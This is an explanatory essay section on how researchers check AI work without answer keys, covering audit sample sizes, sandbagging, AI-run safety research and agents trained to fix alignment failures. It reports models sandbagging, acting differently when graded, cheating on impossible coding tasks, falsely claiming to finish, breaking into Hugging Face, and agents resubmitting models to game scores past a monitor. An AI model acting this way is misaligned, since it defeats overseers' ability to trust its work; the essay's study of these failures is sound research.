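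Planted errors show what share of errors a reviewer catches, but not how many of its comments are right. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check the comments about anything other than the planted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both for a system that looks for errors in AI papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted errors. Researchers also examined all 316 errors it reported in 60 randomly chosen papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

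The catch rate predicts performance on real work only if real mistakes resemble the planted ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 10% of omissions. If researchers plant equal numbers of each, the reviewer catches 50% of the errors. If real papers contain nine omissions for every slip, the reviewer catches only 18%. Litvak considers correcting for this by using the catch rates to estimate how common each kind of error is. If a reviewer catches 10% of omissions and finds five, there are probably about 50. But this fails for any kind of error that no system catches, because the systems would find none whether there were no such errors or thousands.

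If developers also train a model to satisfy the reviewer, the model's remaining errors will probably be harder to catch than planted ones.

### Waiting for the outcome

When a model predicts next month's events, the answers don't exist yet, so they can't have been in its pretraining data and nobody can have tuned the method on them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar test for research. Developers would give a model a problem that people solved after the model's training data ends, and compare its work with the published result.

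Even 100 outcomes may not show whether a forecaster is overconfident. Suppose a model gives 100 independent events a 70% chance each. If its probabilities are exactly right, the number that happen could still easily be anywhere from 61 to 79, so a result of 65 would not show that the model was overconfident. If the events instead all depend on whether there is a recession, the 100 forecasts are closer to a single test. Good short-term forecasts also don't prove that a model can forecast well ten years ahead. And some outcomes are too dangerous to wait for, such as whether an AI system will turn against its developers.

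In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes a way to get some of these answers immediately. At the research organization Transluce, he plans to train an assistant that turns questions about a model into experiments a computer can run. For example, a program could give the model the same tasks with and without a label saying they are part of a safety test, and report any difference in the quality of its work. The assistant would learn from many such programs and their results.

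Running the program supplies the answer, so Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, but that is true only of the program's output. In his example, another language model rates the quality of the work, so a bias in its ratings could make the result misleading. The approach also works only for questions that someone can state precisely enough to test, and it is still a plan.

### How many answers should experts audit?

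Sometimes experts can check a few of a model's answers to the real task, even if checking all of them would cost too much. Such an audit avoids the question of whether a test task resembles the real one. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of the answers that it marks as certain. If experts check a random sample of n of these answers, the chance that they find no errors is

0.95ⁿ

If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, an audit of 25 randomly chosen answers has a 28% chance of finding no errors. Experts need to check 59 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each of their benchmarks. That is enough to reveal a badly broken benchmark, but it could easily miss a 5% rate of wrong labels.

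Finding one error doesn't establish how common errors are. To estimate a 5% error rate to within 2 points either way, with 95% confidence, experts need to check about

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 answers

The experts may also make mistakes. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted almost half of the model's wrong programs after it was trained. The table shows how many answers a random audit must include to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

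| True error rate | Experts catch every error | Experts catch half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 60,000 |

The last column assumes that experts miss errors at random. If they always accept one kind of error, they won't find it however large the sample is.

An audit that finds no errors in 59 answers is decent evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but it is almost no evidence against a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, because it would have only a 0.6% chance of finding one. A model that answers a million questions a day would fail this way about 100 times daily, which could be disastrous if the failure is, for example, recommending a fatal dose.

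Developers can improve their chances of finding a rare failure by choosing which answers to check, such as those on which two models disagree. If one in 100 of the chosen answers contains the failure, checking 299 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this works only for failures that the selection method picks up, and selecting by disagreement misses any mistake that both models make. A sample of today's answers also can't include a failure that appears only in circumstances that haven't happened yet.

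### Is the model trying?

All of these tests use a model's behaviour during the test to predict its behaviour afterwards. A model may give a poor answer because it doesn't know a better one or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Without an answer key, the two are hard to tell apart. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic found that training with weak supervisors can largely remove sandbagging, provided that the model can't tell training from deployment.

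That condition may be hard to meet on the tasks that matter most here. Developers can make the format of training and deployment identical, but they can't easily hide which questions have answers people can check. A capable model might detect this from the question alone. The behaviour of Qi and colleagues' Claude model did depend on signs of grading, although the model behaved worse when those signs were present.

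The assumption that models try their best was probably safe in the early weak-to-strong experiments. The student models were pretrained models fine-tuned on simple questions, and nothing suggests that they were deliberately underperforming. The assumption is less safe for models that reason at length about how people will evaluate them, as the OpenAI models did before they broke into Hugging Face.

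### When AI systems do the safety research

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ask what happens if developers hand research on AI safety itself to AI agents. Geoffrey Irving is one of the authors. They deliberately assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the work, and argue that the results could still be dangerously misleading:

1. The agents' research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own.
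2. Nobody can safely find out by giving that model power and watching what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and there is no clear criterion for correcting them.
4. Training agents to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
5. A safety assessment can therefore look convincing and be wrong, and the error may come to light only after developers have deployed a dangerous model.

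An overall assessment that a model is safe can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten safety studies. If the studies are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and a dangerous model would pass every study if the theory were false. Its chance of passing all ten is then at least 10%, and more studies of the same kind can't bring it below that. AI agents that share training data and parameters are especially likely to share assumptions like this when they produce studies, and existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

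Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that physicists could be wrong for a while without serious harm, whereas a single mistake about a sufficiently powerful AI could be catastrophic. They also expect AI agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones, because the errors may look unfamiliar and reviewers will have far more work to check.

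The argument is persuasive about what could go wrong but less so about how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that current models produce misleading work, but people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They don't measure whether AI research contains more undetected errors than human research. One of the tests they propose would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to try to find them.

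### Failures that developers can measure

Chen and colleagues chose problems for which this danger is smaller. They studied ten failures that benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and made-up claims. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

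Each method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the safety gap it closed on each benchmark. If a method closed 80% of one gap and 5% of another, its score was √(0.8 × 0.05) = 20%, while an ordinary average would have given 42.5%. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. This rewarded agents for fixing the general problem instead of doing very well on one test.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top methods also improved results on an unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another, with conversations of three lengths. The trained models had better average scores than the originals for almost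 every combination of failure and conversation length. These are strong results for work that took a couple of days per failure.

The comparison with people is less clear. The researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents found a better method for all seven failures these people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could test and revise their methods, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but Anthropic says Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human one.

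The gains also came with side effects that the tests could barely detect. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their samples were so small that a method could lower scores by up to about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean better behaviour in the audit. For deception, the agents' winning method did no better in the audit than a mid-ranked method. This comparison covered only two failures and four methods for each, so the evidence is tentative.

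The team also tried a task closer to the one that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had improved its data using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score, so the model it trained may trail the released one by more in ordinary use.

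A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* originally said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. A later version dropped "reliably" from the title, limited the claim to well-characterized failures, and said that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. The new wording is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and checked samples of them by hand, and language models graded some of the answers, so human and machine mistakes could still affect the score.

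The agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures people found in earlier generations of AI systems to predict which failures will appear in the next generation. Developers could use these predictions to decide what to test first, but the training data would leave out any failure that nobody had noticed.
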